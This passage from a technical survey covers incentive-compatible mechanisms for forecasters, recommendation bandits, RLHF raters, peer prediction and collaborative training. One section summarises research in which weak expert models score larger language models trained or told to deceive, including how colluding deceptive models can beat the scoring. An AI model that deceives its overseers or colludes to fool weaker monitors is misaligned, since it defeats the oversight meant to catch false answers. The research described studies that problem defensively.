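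Some learners pick several experts at once. Sadeghi and Fazel (2023), in *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts*, add random noise to each expert's total loss and choose the experts with the lowest results. This avoids treating every possible group as a single expert, which is impractical because there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 experts from 100. Laplace noise makes the method approximately incentive-compatible, but the more familiar Gaussian noise does not.

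### Forecasters who plan ahead

The wagering rule assumes that experts are *myopic*, meaning that they care only about their influence in the next round. This assumption fits poorly when a contest has one prize at the end. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, give an example with a single event whose true probability is 0.5. Alice forecasts 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Alice is the best forecaster but cannot win, because Bob scores best if the event happens and Charlie scores best if it doesn't. If she reports 0 or 1 instead, she wins half the time. The winner of a 2017 basketball forecasting contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website, admitted to skewing his predictions.

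Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) proved in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that this incentive can persist however many events a contest includes, though many people had assumed that a large number would remove it. The best forecaster may gain by reporting more moderate beliefs to protect a lead, whereas extreme forecasts help those behind. Monroe and colleagues also found that two contestants will be roughly honest if they are uncertain enough about the events and about each other's skill.

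One remedy is to hold a lottery for each event. In ELF, a mechanism by Witkowski and colleagues, each lottery awards one point, and a forecaster's chance of winning it rises with the quality of the forecast. The forecaster with the most points wins. Honesty is then the best strategy, but the lotteries add a lot of luck. Frongillo and colleagues suggest choosing the winner at random with probability proportional to $e^{\eta S}$, where $S$ is the forecaster's total quadratic score. This is multiplicative weights again, and has the same form as the random choice of prices for differential privacy. When $\eta$ is small, one forecast barely changes anybody's chances, so the chance of winning rises almost linearly with the score. For $\eta$ below 0.25, any report more than $4\eta$ from the forecaster's belief is worse than some other report, whatever the rivals do.

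Suppose a contest organiser wants to be 95% sure of picking, from 100 forecasters, one whose average squared error is within 0.1 of the best. According to bounds from Frongillo and colleagues, about 444,000 events are enough with ELF and 166,000 with multiplicative weights, which also keeps forecasters' reports within 0.01 of their beliefs. The 2017 Kaggle contest had 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 events. The bounds are conservative, but they offer little assurance for contests of that size.

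For a learner that consults experts over $T$ rounds, the same method has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ measured against the experts' true beliefs. It works for experts who value being chosen in any combination of future rounds. Whether a no-regret learner could make such experts *exactly* honest remained an open question.

Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, found one that does. Before each choice, their learner runs a fresh lottery over the whole record:

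1. For each past event, it draws one expert at random.
2. That expert receives a penalty point with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14\ell$, where $\ell$ is the expert's loss on the event. Nobody else can receive a point for it.
3. The learner consults the expert with the fewest points and breaks ties at random.

A forecast can matter only when the lottery draws the expert who made it. In that case no rival's points depend on the event, so the expert cannot gain, as Alice did, by doing well only when the others do badly. The expert can only reduce the chance of a penalty point, and an honest forecast reduces it most. If the learner drew points for every expert separately, the shared outcome would link their results, and experts would again have an incentive to lie.

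| Method | Experts care about | Honesty | Order of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wagering rule | the next round | exact | $\sqrt{T\ln K}$ |
| Multiplicative weights | any future rounds | approximate | $\sqrt{T\ln K}$ |
| Penalty lottery | any future rounds | exact | $\sqrt{TK}\,\log T$ |

Exact honesty increases regret when there are many experts, because the learner uses only one expert's loss per event. With 100 experts and a million events, $\sqrt{TK}$ is 10,000 and $\sqrt{T \ln K}$ is about 2,100. Komiyama and colleagues think the additional factor of $\log T$ comes from their proof rather than the algorithm, but suspect the factor of $\sqrt{K}$ is unavoidable. A second version of the lottery, for learners that see only one forecast per round, has regret of order $T^{2/3}K^{1/3}\log T$.

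The proof also assumes that each expert believes the events are independent, meaning that one result has no bearing on the next. Football forecasters would not meet this condition, because a surprising win makes a team look stronger the following week. The paper does not say how much such an expert could gain by lying.

Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *WOMAC* that, to their knowledge, no meaningful competition has used ELF or its approximate successor, partly because organisers don't want to pick winners by lottery. Their mechanism involves no lottery and scores each forecaster against the combination of the other forecasters' predictions that best fits the outcomes in hindsight. If an event with a true probability of 0.05 happens, a forecaster who said 0.06 scores badly against the outcome but well against a combined forecast of 0.04. On real forecasting data, these scores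 predicted performance on new questions better than the usual scores did. Srinivasan and colleagues proved that honesty can be an equilibrium if the organiser scores forecasts against the true probabilities, but they have no such proof for the combined forecast. A colluding group might also be able to shift the combined forecast.

### Publishers who choose their headlines

A recommendation system has to learn about options whose owners decide how to present them. *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation* (Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues, 2023) models this as a *strategic click-bandit*. Each arm is a publisher or seller with a fixed quality $\mu$ between 0 and 1, which is the average value users get after clicking. After the platform announces its algorithm, each publisher chooses a click rate $s$ by making its headline or photograph more or less enticing,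 and tries to get as many clicks as possible.

The platform wants clicks too, but not from people who will be disappointed. One way to express this is the payoff

$$u(s,\mu) = s\mu - \lambda(s-\mu)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much a misleading headline hurts the platform. The platform's preferred click rate is $(1 + \tfrac{1}{2\lambda})\mu$, slightly above the quality, because it likes a little salesmanship. With $\lambda = 5$ and a quality of 0.8, the preferred rate is 0.88 and earns the platform 0.672 per recommendation. If the publisher writes a headline that everyone clicks, the platform earns 0.60.

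The problem would remain even if the platform knew every publisher's quality and click rate. Suppose the second-best publisher has a quality of 0.7. It can offer the platform at most about 0.51, at a click rate of 0.77. A platform that always picks the best available option will therefore keep recommending the best publisher even at a click rate of 1, and lose 0.072 each time, or 3,600 over 50,000 recommendations. The publisher has no reason to tone down its headlines unless the platform is willing to give up its best option.

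UCB-S, the algorithm of Kleine Buening and colleagues, uses that threat. The platform compares clicks with what happens after them, because a high click rate alone could reflect good content. It estimates each publisher's click rate from $n$ recommendations and its quality from $m$ clicks, with margins of error of $\sqrt{2\ln T/n}$ and $\sqrt{2\ln T/m}$, respectively. It then uses the plausible range of qualities to calculate the range of click rates it would want. If the publisher's plausible click rates lie entirely outside that range, the platform never recommends the publisher again. Among the remaining publishers, it recommends the one with the highest plausible quality. If it has dropped every publisher, it picks one at random.

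In the example, a publisher with a click rate of 1 would be dropped after about 6,600 of 50,000 recommendations. At a rate of 0.92, even 50,000 recommendations would not provide enough evidence to drop it. The publisher can therefore exaggerate a little, but the platform then loses only 0.008 per recommendation instead of 0.072. A publisher that chooses the preferred rate is almost never dropped by mistake.

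In every Nash equilibrium among the publishers, the platform's regret is at most of order $\sqrt{KT\log T}$, where $K$ is the number of publishers. No algorithm can do much better. The best publishers stay close to the preferred click rate because the platform recommends them often and collects the most evidence about them. Weaker publishers exaggerate more, in proportion to how far their quality falls short of the best, but the platform seldom recommends them.

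Kleine Buening and colleagues simulated four publishers with qualities between 0.675 and 0.75. Each started with a click rate of 1 and, after each of 20 runs of 50,000 rounds, changed it in whichever direction brought more clicks. Under UCB-S, the best publisher settled close to the platform's preferred rate for it. The others ended above their preferred rates, and the gap was larger for lower-quality publishers. Under ordinary UCB, all four stayed near 1. UCB-S did worse than UCB at first because it eliminated all four publishers and had to choose at random. A platform that introduced such a rule would need to tolerate bad recommendations until publishers adapted.

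In the model, publishers choose a click rate only once per run. It is an open question whether the threat still works if they can change headlines during a run, for example by behaving well until the platform has gathered favourable evidence. The threat also relies on a measure of quality that publishers cannot fake, and on dropped publishers not returning under a new name.

Payments can partly replace threats as an incentive. *Multi-armed bandit problems with strategic arms*, by Braverman and colleagues, considers arms that see their rewards privately, pass some on to the learner and keep the rest. *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting* (2025) combines bonuses with the gradual elimination of weak arms, and proves that truthful reporting is each arm's best strategy under this scheme, whatever the others do.

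Guarantees that cover sellers who misreport their products' features require stronger assumptions. *MESHA* (2026) points out that the method in *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits* requires an arm's reported average to match its true average. *COBRA* requires that the learner's optimistic estimates never fall below the true rewards, a condition that can fail when several sellers manipulate their data at once.

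## Combining preferences when raters exaggerate

When raters want different things from a chatbot, the learner can't check their reports against a later outcome as it could with forecasts, so no outcome will expose a rater who exaggerates. The learner's protection has to come from how it combines the reports.

Suppose three raters decide how long a chatbot's answers should be, on a scale from 0 to 10, and their ideal lengths are 2, 4 and 6. The table shows what the third rater can achieve.

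| Third rater's report | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (honest) | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 5.33 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 |

If the developer uses the mean, the rater who wants 6 can bring the result closer to 6 by reporting 10. With the median, any report above 4 changes nothing, and any report below 4 moves the result further from 6. The rater who wants 2 can't gain by exaggerating either, and the rater who wants 4 is already satisfied. The median is therefore strategyproof, provided each rater likes the result less the further it moves from their ideal in either direction.

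The other raters can exaggerate too. If the three report 0, 2 and 10, the mean is 4 again and nobody can gain by changing their report. They would report the same numbers if the third rater wanted 9, even though the honest mean would then be 5. Once everyone exaggerates in this example, a more extreme wish no longer moves the mean, although people usually defend averaging because it takes extreme wishes into account.

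### How one rater can redirect a model

Kleine Buening and colleagues describe each of a language model's answers by $d$ numerical features, such as its length or accuracy. Rater $i$ values answer $a$ to prompt $s$ at $\theta_i \cdot \phi(s,a)$, where $\phi(s,a)$ lists the answer's features and the weights $\theta_i$ are private. Each of $k$ raters compares $n$ pairs of answers. A strategic rater picks false weights and uses them in every comparison. The developer estimates the weights from the raters' choices and trains the model. Welfare is the average value of the model's answers across raters, measured by their true weights.

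Raters can exaggerate even when a comparison records only which answer they prefer. A one-point preference for answer A implies picking it 73% of the time, so a rater with that preference who picks it every time makes the preference look much stronger than it is.

One rater can ruin the result by exaggerating on a feature that nobody cares about. Suppose five raters choose between two answers with these features:

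| | Accuracy | Mentions of a product | Bullet points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer A** | 0.990 | 0 | 0 |
| **Answer B** | 0 | 0.1 | 0.995 |

Four raters care only about accuracy, each with a weight of 0.25. The fifth sells the product and puts a weight of 1, the most the developer allows, on mentions of it. If everyone is honest, option A has a total value of 0.99 and option B has 0.1, so a developer who maximises the total picks A. But if the seller claims to care only about bullet points, with a weight of 1, B's apparent total rises to 0.995 and the developer picks B, even though its true total is still 0.1. Overstating an interest in the product wouldn't get B chosen, because that weight is already at its limit and B barely mentions the product. Kleine Buening and colleagues use an example of this form to prove that a single strategic rater can push welfare arbitrarily close to zero.

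The lie works because the other raters report mild preferences honestly. If all four claimed a weight of 1 on accuracy, A would win by 3.96 to 0.995.

Maximising the value to the worst-off rater, as MaxMin-RLHF does, also rewards exaggeration. Suppose answer A offers 0.5 of each of two features, while B offers 0.75 of the first and none of the second. One rater gives the first feature a weight of 1 and doesn't care about the second, and the other gives each a weight of 0.5. A is worth 0.5 to both raters, whereas B is worth 0.75 to the first and 0.375 to the second, so the developer picks A. If the first rater pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, A appears to be worth nothing to them. The developer then picks B, and the first rater gains 0.25.

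### Why a strategyproof rule can lose almost everything

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that no strategyproof algorithm can avoid heavy losses in every case. Their proof rests on the *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem* about elections. If a strategyproof voting rule doesn't use chance and at least three candidates can win, the rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always gets their first choice.

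The argument has four steps:

1. Any election can be turned into an RLHF problem with one prompt. Each candidate becomes an answer with a feature of its own. A rater's weight is 1 for their favourite answer, slightly less than 1 for their second choice and close to 0 for the rest. A strategyproof training algorithm therefore also gives a strategyproof voting rule.
2. At least three answers must be able to win. When all raters agree, the algorithm has to pick their first or second choice, because anything else is nearly worthless. With four or more answers, an algorithm that only ever picked from the same two would sometimes fail this test.
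3. By the theorem, an algorithm that doesn't use chance must then be a dictatorship.
4. Suppose the dictator's favourite answer is nearly worthless to everyone else, and the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favourite. The dictator's favourite has an average value of about $1/k$, while the second choice has an average value of nearly 1.

In the worst case, a strategyproof algorithm therefore achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare. With ten raters, that is at most 10%.

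Choosing at random doesn't help. Gibbard showed that a strategyproof voting rule that uses chance must be a lottery over dictatorships and rules that only choose between two fixed candidates. Suppose ten sellers each want a chatbot to recommend their own product, but would be almost as happy with a neutral answer that lists all ten. The neutral answer has an average value of nearly 1, and a recommendation of any single product about 0.1. Under a dictatorship, one seller decides and picks their own product. A rule limited to two answers could include the neutral one, but seldom does, because the proof allows for so many possible neutral answers.

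This result assumes that raters may rank the answers in any order and that no money changes hands. It also applies to worst-case performance and to rules that are exactly strategyproof. A developer who can relax one of these conditions may be able to do much better.

### A median of estimated preferences

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose an algorithm called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, which is only approximately strategyproof. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that best explains a rater's choices. The algorithm works as follows:

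1. It keeps each rater's $n$ comparisons separate and computes an MLE for each rater.
2. Around each estimate, it draws a region that probably contains the weights the rater used. The region shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.
3. For any choice of weights from these regions, one set per rater, it takes the median weight on each feature separately. This is the *coordinate-wise median*.
4. It scores each policy the model could follow by the policy's value under the least favourable of these medians.
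5. It trains the model to follow the policy with the highest score.

With enough comparisons to estimate the weights exactly, the median weights in the bullet-point example are 0.25 for accuracy and 0 for the other two features. They are the same whether or not the seller lies, so the developer picks A either way.

The first guarantee limits what a rater can gain by lying. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gain is at most a constant times

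$$\kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The factor $\kappa_i$ is large when the rater's comparisons reveal little about some of the policies the model might learn. It has to cover all of those policies because a lie could lead to any of them. Raters cannot change $\kappa_i$ because it depends on the questions and not on the answers. Collecting four times as many comparisons halves the bound.

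The second guarantee limits the loss of welfare to a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} + k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The first term is the cost of using medians instead of averages, and it shrinks as the number of raters grows. The second is the cost of estimating the weights. It grows with the number of raters, so a developer who doubles the number of raters needs about four times as many comparisons from each of them to keep this term constant.

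These guarantees don't contradict the impossibility result because they hold only under extra assumptions. The welfare guarantee assumes that the raters' weights are drawn at random from a common distribution, and both guarantees assume limits on how the features of the model's answers can vary.

### When features trade off against each other

Using the median weight for each feature removes the incentive to exaggerate if the developer can set each feature anywhere between its minimum and maximum, whatever the values of the others. The possible combinations of average features then form a box, and the best policy maximises every feature with a positive median weight and minimises every feature with a negative one. A rater who likes humour therefore cares only about whether the median weight on humour is positive. If it's already positive, the rater has what they want, and if it's negative,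 claiming to like humour even more doesn't change its sign.

That reasoning fails when improving one feature makes another worse. Suppose a chatbot can give three kinds of answer:

| | Detail | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| **Long** | 1 | 0 |
| **Medium** | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| **Short** | 0 | 1 |

The first rater's weights on detail and brevity are 1 and 0.3, the second's are 0.5 and 0, and the third's are 0.5 and 1. The median weights are 0.5 and 0.3, so medium answers score 0.56, long answers 0.5 and short answers 0.3. The developer chooses medium answers, which are worth 0.91 to the first rater. If that rater claims not to care about brevity, the median weight on brevity falls to 0 and the developer chooses long answers, which are worth 1 to that rater. The rater would gain nothing by lying if the chatbot could be fully detailed and fully brief at once.

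Language models face many trade-offs like this. For example, a more cautious model refuses more legitimate requests, and a more agreeable one corrects fewer mistakes. *Strategy-proof choice on strictly convex frontiers* (2026) studies choices along a smoothly curved limit, where getting more of one thing always means getting less of another. Such a curve lacks the structure that makes medians work, and the paper's result is again a dictatorship. The box assumption seems more plausible for a few separate matters of style, such as whether to use emoji and whether to write in British or American English.

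Coordinate-wise medians can also do badly when the possible outcomes form a box. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) gives the example of three voters who want (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). The coordinate-wise median is (0,0,0), which is not a mixture of their wishes. Suppose instead that the developer can set each of three features anywhere from 0 to 1, and that each rater gives a weight of 1 to a different feature and −0.01 to the other two. All three median weights are then −0.01, so the developer sets every feature to 0 and every rater gets 0. Setting every feature to 1 would give each rater 0.98.

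Adding more raters wouldn't fix this. With three million raters split into three equal groups, the medians would still be −0.01 and the averages about 0.33. The first term of the welfare guarantee can shrink only if medians approach averages as the number of raters grows, which happens when weights are spread symmetrically. A symmetric spread is unlikely for features that matter a lot to a minority, such as formatting that works with a screen reader.

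A developer who wants a strategyproof rule may have few alternatives to the median. Suppose people vote on a point in a plane, and each wants it as close as possible to their own ideal. According to results collected in *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020), every strategyproof rule that treats voters alike and respects unanimous wishes is then a coordinate-wise median, sometimes with a few fixed votes added.

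### Counting only which answer each rater prefers

Another approach ignores how strongly raters feel. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, consider a model that chooses randomly between two given answers, picking each with the probability it learned from pooled comparisons. If the questions in use are the same as those in training, every rater does as well on average as if the developer picked a random rater for each question and copied that rater's choice.

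Suppose one of ten raters values answer A one point more than answer B. If that rater always picks A instead of picking it 73% of the time, the model's chance of giving A rises by 2.7 percentage points, so ordinary RLHF rewards exaggeration. But once a rater always picks the answer they prefer, they have nothing left to exaggerate, and picking the other answer would only hurt them. If all raters behave this way, the system is strategyproof, as is a majority vote on each question.

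This approach doesn't need features to form a box, because raters vote on each question separately. The drawback is that strong preferences count no more than weak ones. Suppose one of ten raters would gain 100 if the model gave A instead of B, and the other nine would each lose 1. The model gives A only 10% of the time, although always giving A would be worth 91 more in total than always giving B. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the ratio between the best possible welfare and the welfare such a system achieves has no upper limit.

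Losses were much smaller in data on real people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers. These data contained no extreme conflicts between a minority with strong preferences and a mildly opposed majority. Still, the 2,387 people who had compared language-model answers disagreed about which answers were better, not only about how much better they were. Some of them would have been worse off with the trained model than with one that chose answers by coin toss.

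Those estimates assume that people's preferences depend linearly on 15 features. This preference model correctly predicted 74.5% of held-out choices, so it misses much of what people want. The strategyproofness result also requires the AI system to keep choosing answers in proportion to the votes. Developers often train a system towards the highest-scoring answers instead, which can make the bullet-point lie work again.

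### Charging groups for their effect on others

With payments, a system can take strong preferences into account without rewarding exaggeration. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine a company that fine-tunes one model for several groups, such as the departments of a firm or the hospitals in a city. Each group reports its size and a reward model, which assigns a value to every possible text. The company maximises the total value to all members, minus a penalty for moving the model too far from its starting point. Because the company rescales each group's values, for example to make the highest 1, a group can't gain influence by multiplying all its values by ten.

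Groups can still lie about the texts they like least. Suppose the starting model gives two answers, X and Y, equally often. Group 1 values X at 1 and Y at 0.5, group 2 values X at 0.5 and Y at 1, and each group has one member. Under a standard penalty (KL divergence with a weight of 1), the model stays at 50–50 if both groups report honestly. If group 1 instead reports that Y is worth 0, the trained model gives X 62% of the time. Sun and colleagues prove that if a group values some texts more than others, and values even its least favourite above zero, such a lie always benefits the group, whatever the other groups report. They show that honest reporting is usually not the best strategy in other cases either.

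Their remedy extends the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which charges each participant for the harm its presence does to the others. Let $S_{-i}(\theta)$ be the total value of model $\theta$ to everyone except group $i$, minus the penalty for changing the model. If $\theta^*$ is the model trained for all groups and $\theta_{-i}$ is the one the company would have trained without group $i$, that group pays

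$$p_i = S_{-i}(\theta_{-i}) - S_{-i}(\theta^*).$$

In the example, group 1's results are as follows.

| | Honest | Claims Y is worthless |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the model to group 1 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Payment | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Net result | 0.72 | 0.69 |

After the payment, group 1 is left with the total value of $\theta^*$ to all groups, minus the penalty for changing the model and an amount that group 1 cannot influence. It therefore wants the company to maximise the true total, which the company does when group 1 is honest. This makes the mechanism strategyproof, and an honest group never loses by taking part. The formula also removes a group's incentive to overstate its size.

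The company has little choice of formula. For standard penalties such as KL divergence, any payment rule that makes honesty the best strategy differs from this one only by amounts that don't depend on the group's own report. The company could add a fixed fee to help cover its training costs, but an honest group might then do better by not taking part.

If errors in measuring a group's values are at most $\varepsilon$ for any text, a group with $w$ members can gain at most $2w\varepsilon$ by lying. The main practical difficulty is computing $\theta_{-i}$, which requires an additional training run for each group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The company can use checkpoints saved while training the main model, which requires no extra training but no longer strictly guarantees honesty, because the checkpoints depend on the group's report. Or it can train each additional model only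 briefly, which preserves the guarantee but may mean the company has to pay some groups.

They tested the payments on Llama-2 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. In one task, one group wanted a harmless assistant and the other a funny one. In the other, the groups wanted different qualities in summaries of Reddit posts. The groups had three and seven members, five each, or seven and three. A group could overstate its size or shift its reported values away from the other group's. Both lies produced a model the lying group liked better, but once the group had to pay, it did best overall by being honest in every case.

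No real people took part, and the theorem already implied the result, so the main finding is that simple lies are profitable on a real language model when there are no payments. To save computation, the researchers chose each final model from a fixed set of blends of models they had already trained. The experiment therefore did not test how much computation the extra training runs would take in practice.

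Most raters cannot write down a reward model. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025) compute VCG payments from pairwise comparisons instead. With $K$ comparisons per participant, the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{K}$, the same rate as for the median algorithm. An honest participant may also lose up to that amount. They tested the method on a simulated electricity market in which households compare ways of shifting their energy use, but it has not been tried on language models.

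### Payments or medians

Payments lead to better decisions when the company can collect them. With VCG payments, the ten sellers would get their neutral answer and the three camps would get all three features, because the company takes the strength of preferences into account and still maximises the total. Features don't need to form a box either. But every group must be able to express its preferences in money, which gives richer groups more influence. This seems acceptable for companies that share a commercial model, but much less so for deciding how a public chatbot should discuss politics.

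The VCG formula also requires an objective that adds up the groups' values, so it doesn't cover a developer who wants to help the worst-off group. An and Du describe neural networks that learn payment rules for auctions. The training program searches for profitable lies and penalises the network when it finds one. If the search is too weak, the rule appears to make lying unprofitable in training but still rewards lies the search missed.

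Medians require no payments, but they need many comparisons from each rater. In the data on language-model answers, $k = 2{,}387$ raters made an average of $n = 57$ comparisons each. With $d = 15$ features, $k\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 1,200, so the limit on lost welfare, ignoring constants and the coverage factor, is far larger than any possible loss. The limit on what one rater can gain by lying is more useful because it hardly depends on the number of raters, but $\sqrt{d/n}$ is still about 0.5. Someone who presses a thumbs-up button twice a month provides far too little information for either guarantee.

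VCG payments therefore seem best suited to a small number of identifiable organisations, and medians to paid raters who judge a few independent features. For occasional votes from the public, counting only which answer each person prefers is simpler and doesn't require estimating anyone's weights.

None of these methods prevents collusion. Suppose a third group with the same tastes as group 1 joins the payment example. If everyone is honest, groups 1 and 3 each get a net result of 0.78. If both claim that Y is worthless, each gets 0.82, because each group's lie makes the other's influence look less harmful. Groups can also manipulate the coordinate-wise median, and a person who secretly controls several accounts doesn't need partners.

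## Paying for reports and training updates that are hard to check

When no later outcome can show whether a rater judged a chatbot's answer correctly, the platform can use *peer prediction*. It pays each rater according to how well their report helps to predict another rater's report on the same item.

Suppose two raters each read an answer and find it either good or faulty. Both find it good in 60% of cases, both find a fault in 10%, and only one of them finds a fault in the remaining 30%. A rater who finds a fault therefore expects the other to find one only 40% of the time. If the platform paid raters for agreeing, this rater would earn more on average by reporting "good".

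Peer prediction avoids this by turning each report into a forecast of what the other rater will find. A rater should expect the other to find the answer good with probability 80% after finding it good, and with probability 60% after finding a fault. The platform makes the matching forecast on the rater's behalf and grades it with the Brier score. The table shows the resulting payments in cents.

| | Other reports "good" | Other reports "faulty" |
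|---|---|---|
| **Rater reports "good"** | 96 | 36 |
| **Rater reports "faulty"** | 84 | 64 |

If the other rater is honest, someone who finds a fault earns an average of 76 by reporting it and 72 by hiding it. Someone who finds the answer good earns 84 by saying so and 80 by inventing a fault. Honesty is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

Honest reporting isn't the only equilibrium. If one rater always reports "good", the other's best response is to do the same. Both then earn 96 without reading anything, compared with an average of 82 when both are honest. Always reporting "faulty" is also an equilibrium, but it pays only 64.

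The incentive to read is also weak. A rater who reports "good" without reading earns an average of 81 cents when paired with an honest partner, one cent less than an honest reader. If reading takes 50 cents' worth of effort, the platform has to multiply the payments by more than 50 to make reading worthwhile. It can then subtract a fixed fee from each payment without changing the incentives.

The payments determine how much an outsider must spend to get false reports. In this example, lying about a faulty answer costs a seller 4 cents on average, which would deter hardly any seller.

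Collusion also changes honest raters' incentives. Suppose the platform pairs raters at random and some of them always report "good". For a rater who finds a fault, reporting it pays best only if the other rater reports "good" less than 70% of the time. The other rater does so 60% of the time when everyone else is honest, and 70% of the time when a quarter of the raters always report "good". Beyond that point, raters outside the group also earn more by always reporting "good".

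### Making the easy answer unprofitable

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced payments of this kind in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). Their scheme requires the raters and the platform to agree on all the probabilities in advance. Witkowski and Parkes relaxed that requirement in 2012, according to *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023).

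*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) addresses the uninformative equilibrium by having each rater judge several items. The platform pays a dollar if two raters agree about the same item, and takes a dollar back if their reports on two different items agree. Raters who always report "good" agree in both comparisons and earn nothing. In the example, honest raters agree about the same answer 70% of the time and about different answers 62.5% of the time, so they earn 7.5 cents on average.

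The subtraction also encourages raters to report unusual findings. A rater who finds a fault and reports it will match the other rater 40% of the time, compared with 25% if the other rater had judged a different answer, a difference of 15 percentage points. If the rater hides the fault, they will match 60% of the time, but they would match 75% of the time if the other rater had judged a different answer, so the difference is minus 15 points. The platform doesn't need to know any of these probabilities.

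Raters can still agree to judge something easier, such as length. Suppose half the answers are long, and both raters call every long answer good and every short one faulty. Their ratings always match on the same answer and match half the time on different answers, so they earn 50 cents, far more than honest raters. Dorner and colleagues cite a 2014 proof by Waggoner and Chen that peer prediction elicits common knowledge rather than the truth. If all the raters enjoy flattery, for example, a platform could end up paying them to reward it.

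Experiments with people have given mixed results. In one that Dorner and colleagues cite, raters settled on dishonest strategies even though an honest equilibrium existed. In another, forecasts made under peer prediction were about as accurate as forecasts scored against real outcomes.

### Weak models that grade stronger ones

A developer faces a similar problem when a language model becomes better at a task than anyone who could check its work. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to compare several models' answers without an answer key. A separate model, the *expert*, estimates how likely one participant is to give a particular answer, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer. If $A_s$ is the answer being graded and $A_t$ the answer to predict, the score is

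$$\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t).$$

If reading $A_s$ raises the expert's estimate from 1% to 4%, the score is $\ln 4$, or about 1.4. If it lowers the estimate to 0.5%, the score is about −0.7. The procedure averages the scores over all pairs of participants. The idea is that a model which understands a problem can help the expert foresee both correct answers and other models' mistakes.

In theory, this removes the reward for an uninformative answer. If all participants always gave the same reply, an expert who knew this would predict it perfectly without help, so every score would be zero. Qiu and colleagues show that if participants and experts share the same beliefs about how likely various answers are, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher payoff.

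A second theorem allows those beliefs to differ, but it requires many participants and experts. The number depends on how strongly one answer can change the probability of another and on how far the models' beliefs can differ. Suppose these two limits, measured on a logarithmic scale, add up to 2, and each question has four possible answers. The formula then requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts to be 95% sure that nobody can gain more than 0.1 by lying. The main training experiment used four participants and one expert, so the theorem does not explain its success.

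That experiment used 37,079 questions from 85 subjects. Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used an expert model with only 135 million parameters to score answers, and trained Llama on 120,000 pairs to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy, and it worked better than asking a seven-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly.

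In other tests, two copies of the same model answered each question, one told to be honest and the other told to deceive. An expert with 360 million parameters gave the honest copy of a three-billion-parameter model the higher score on 80% of questions. Ordinary AI judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on what it reads because it can't work out the answer alone, so honest answers help it more and misleading ones do more damage.

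The results were uneven, however. With one three-billion-parameter expert, the honest copy of a seven-billion-parameter model scored higher on only 44% of questions, which is below chance. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. With a seven-billion-parameter expert, higher scores went with less accurate answers overall, whereas direct judgements by a model of that size were moderately useful. Peer prediction therefore seems worth trying mainly when the only models a developer trusts are much weaker than those it wants to check.

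Collusion is the largest gap, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, because their theorems cover only a participant who lies alone. In their experiments with four participants, a seven-billion-parameter expert gave honest participants higher scores when one participant was deceptive, but gave deceptive participants higher scores when two or three were. A smaller expert still favoured honesty when two were deceptive, but its results were mixed when three were. Participants who agreed on the same lie in advance would presumably do better. If the expert's predictions don't account for the agreement, it assigns the shared answer a low probability at first and a high one after seeing a copy, so each copy earns the others a high score.

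### Why competitors spoil each other's models

In collaborative training, the reports are *gradients*, lists of small changes to a model's parameters that would reduce its errors on one participant's data. A server averages them and updates the shared model. In this way, hospitals or firms may want to pool what they have learned, but firms that compete for the same customers also benefit when their rivals' models are bad.

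Dorner and colleagues begin with the simpler task of estimating an average. Suppose ten firms each send an estimate based on their own data, and the server returns the mean. If one firm adds random noise with a variance of 100 to its estimate, it increases every rival's expected squared error by $100/10^2 = 1$. Because it knows what it added, it can subtract the noise from the result and lose no accuracy. More noise always helps the firm as long as its rivals give the shared result any weight. They proved that the game has no equilibrium in which every firm's distortions stay finite, even if firms can protect themselves by relying more on their own data.

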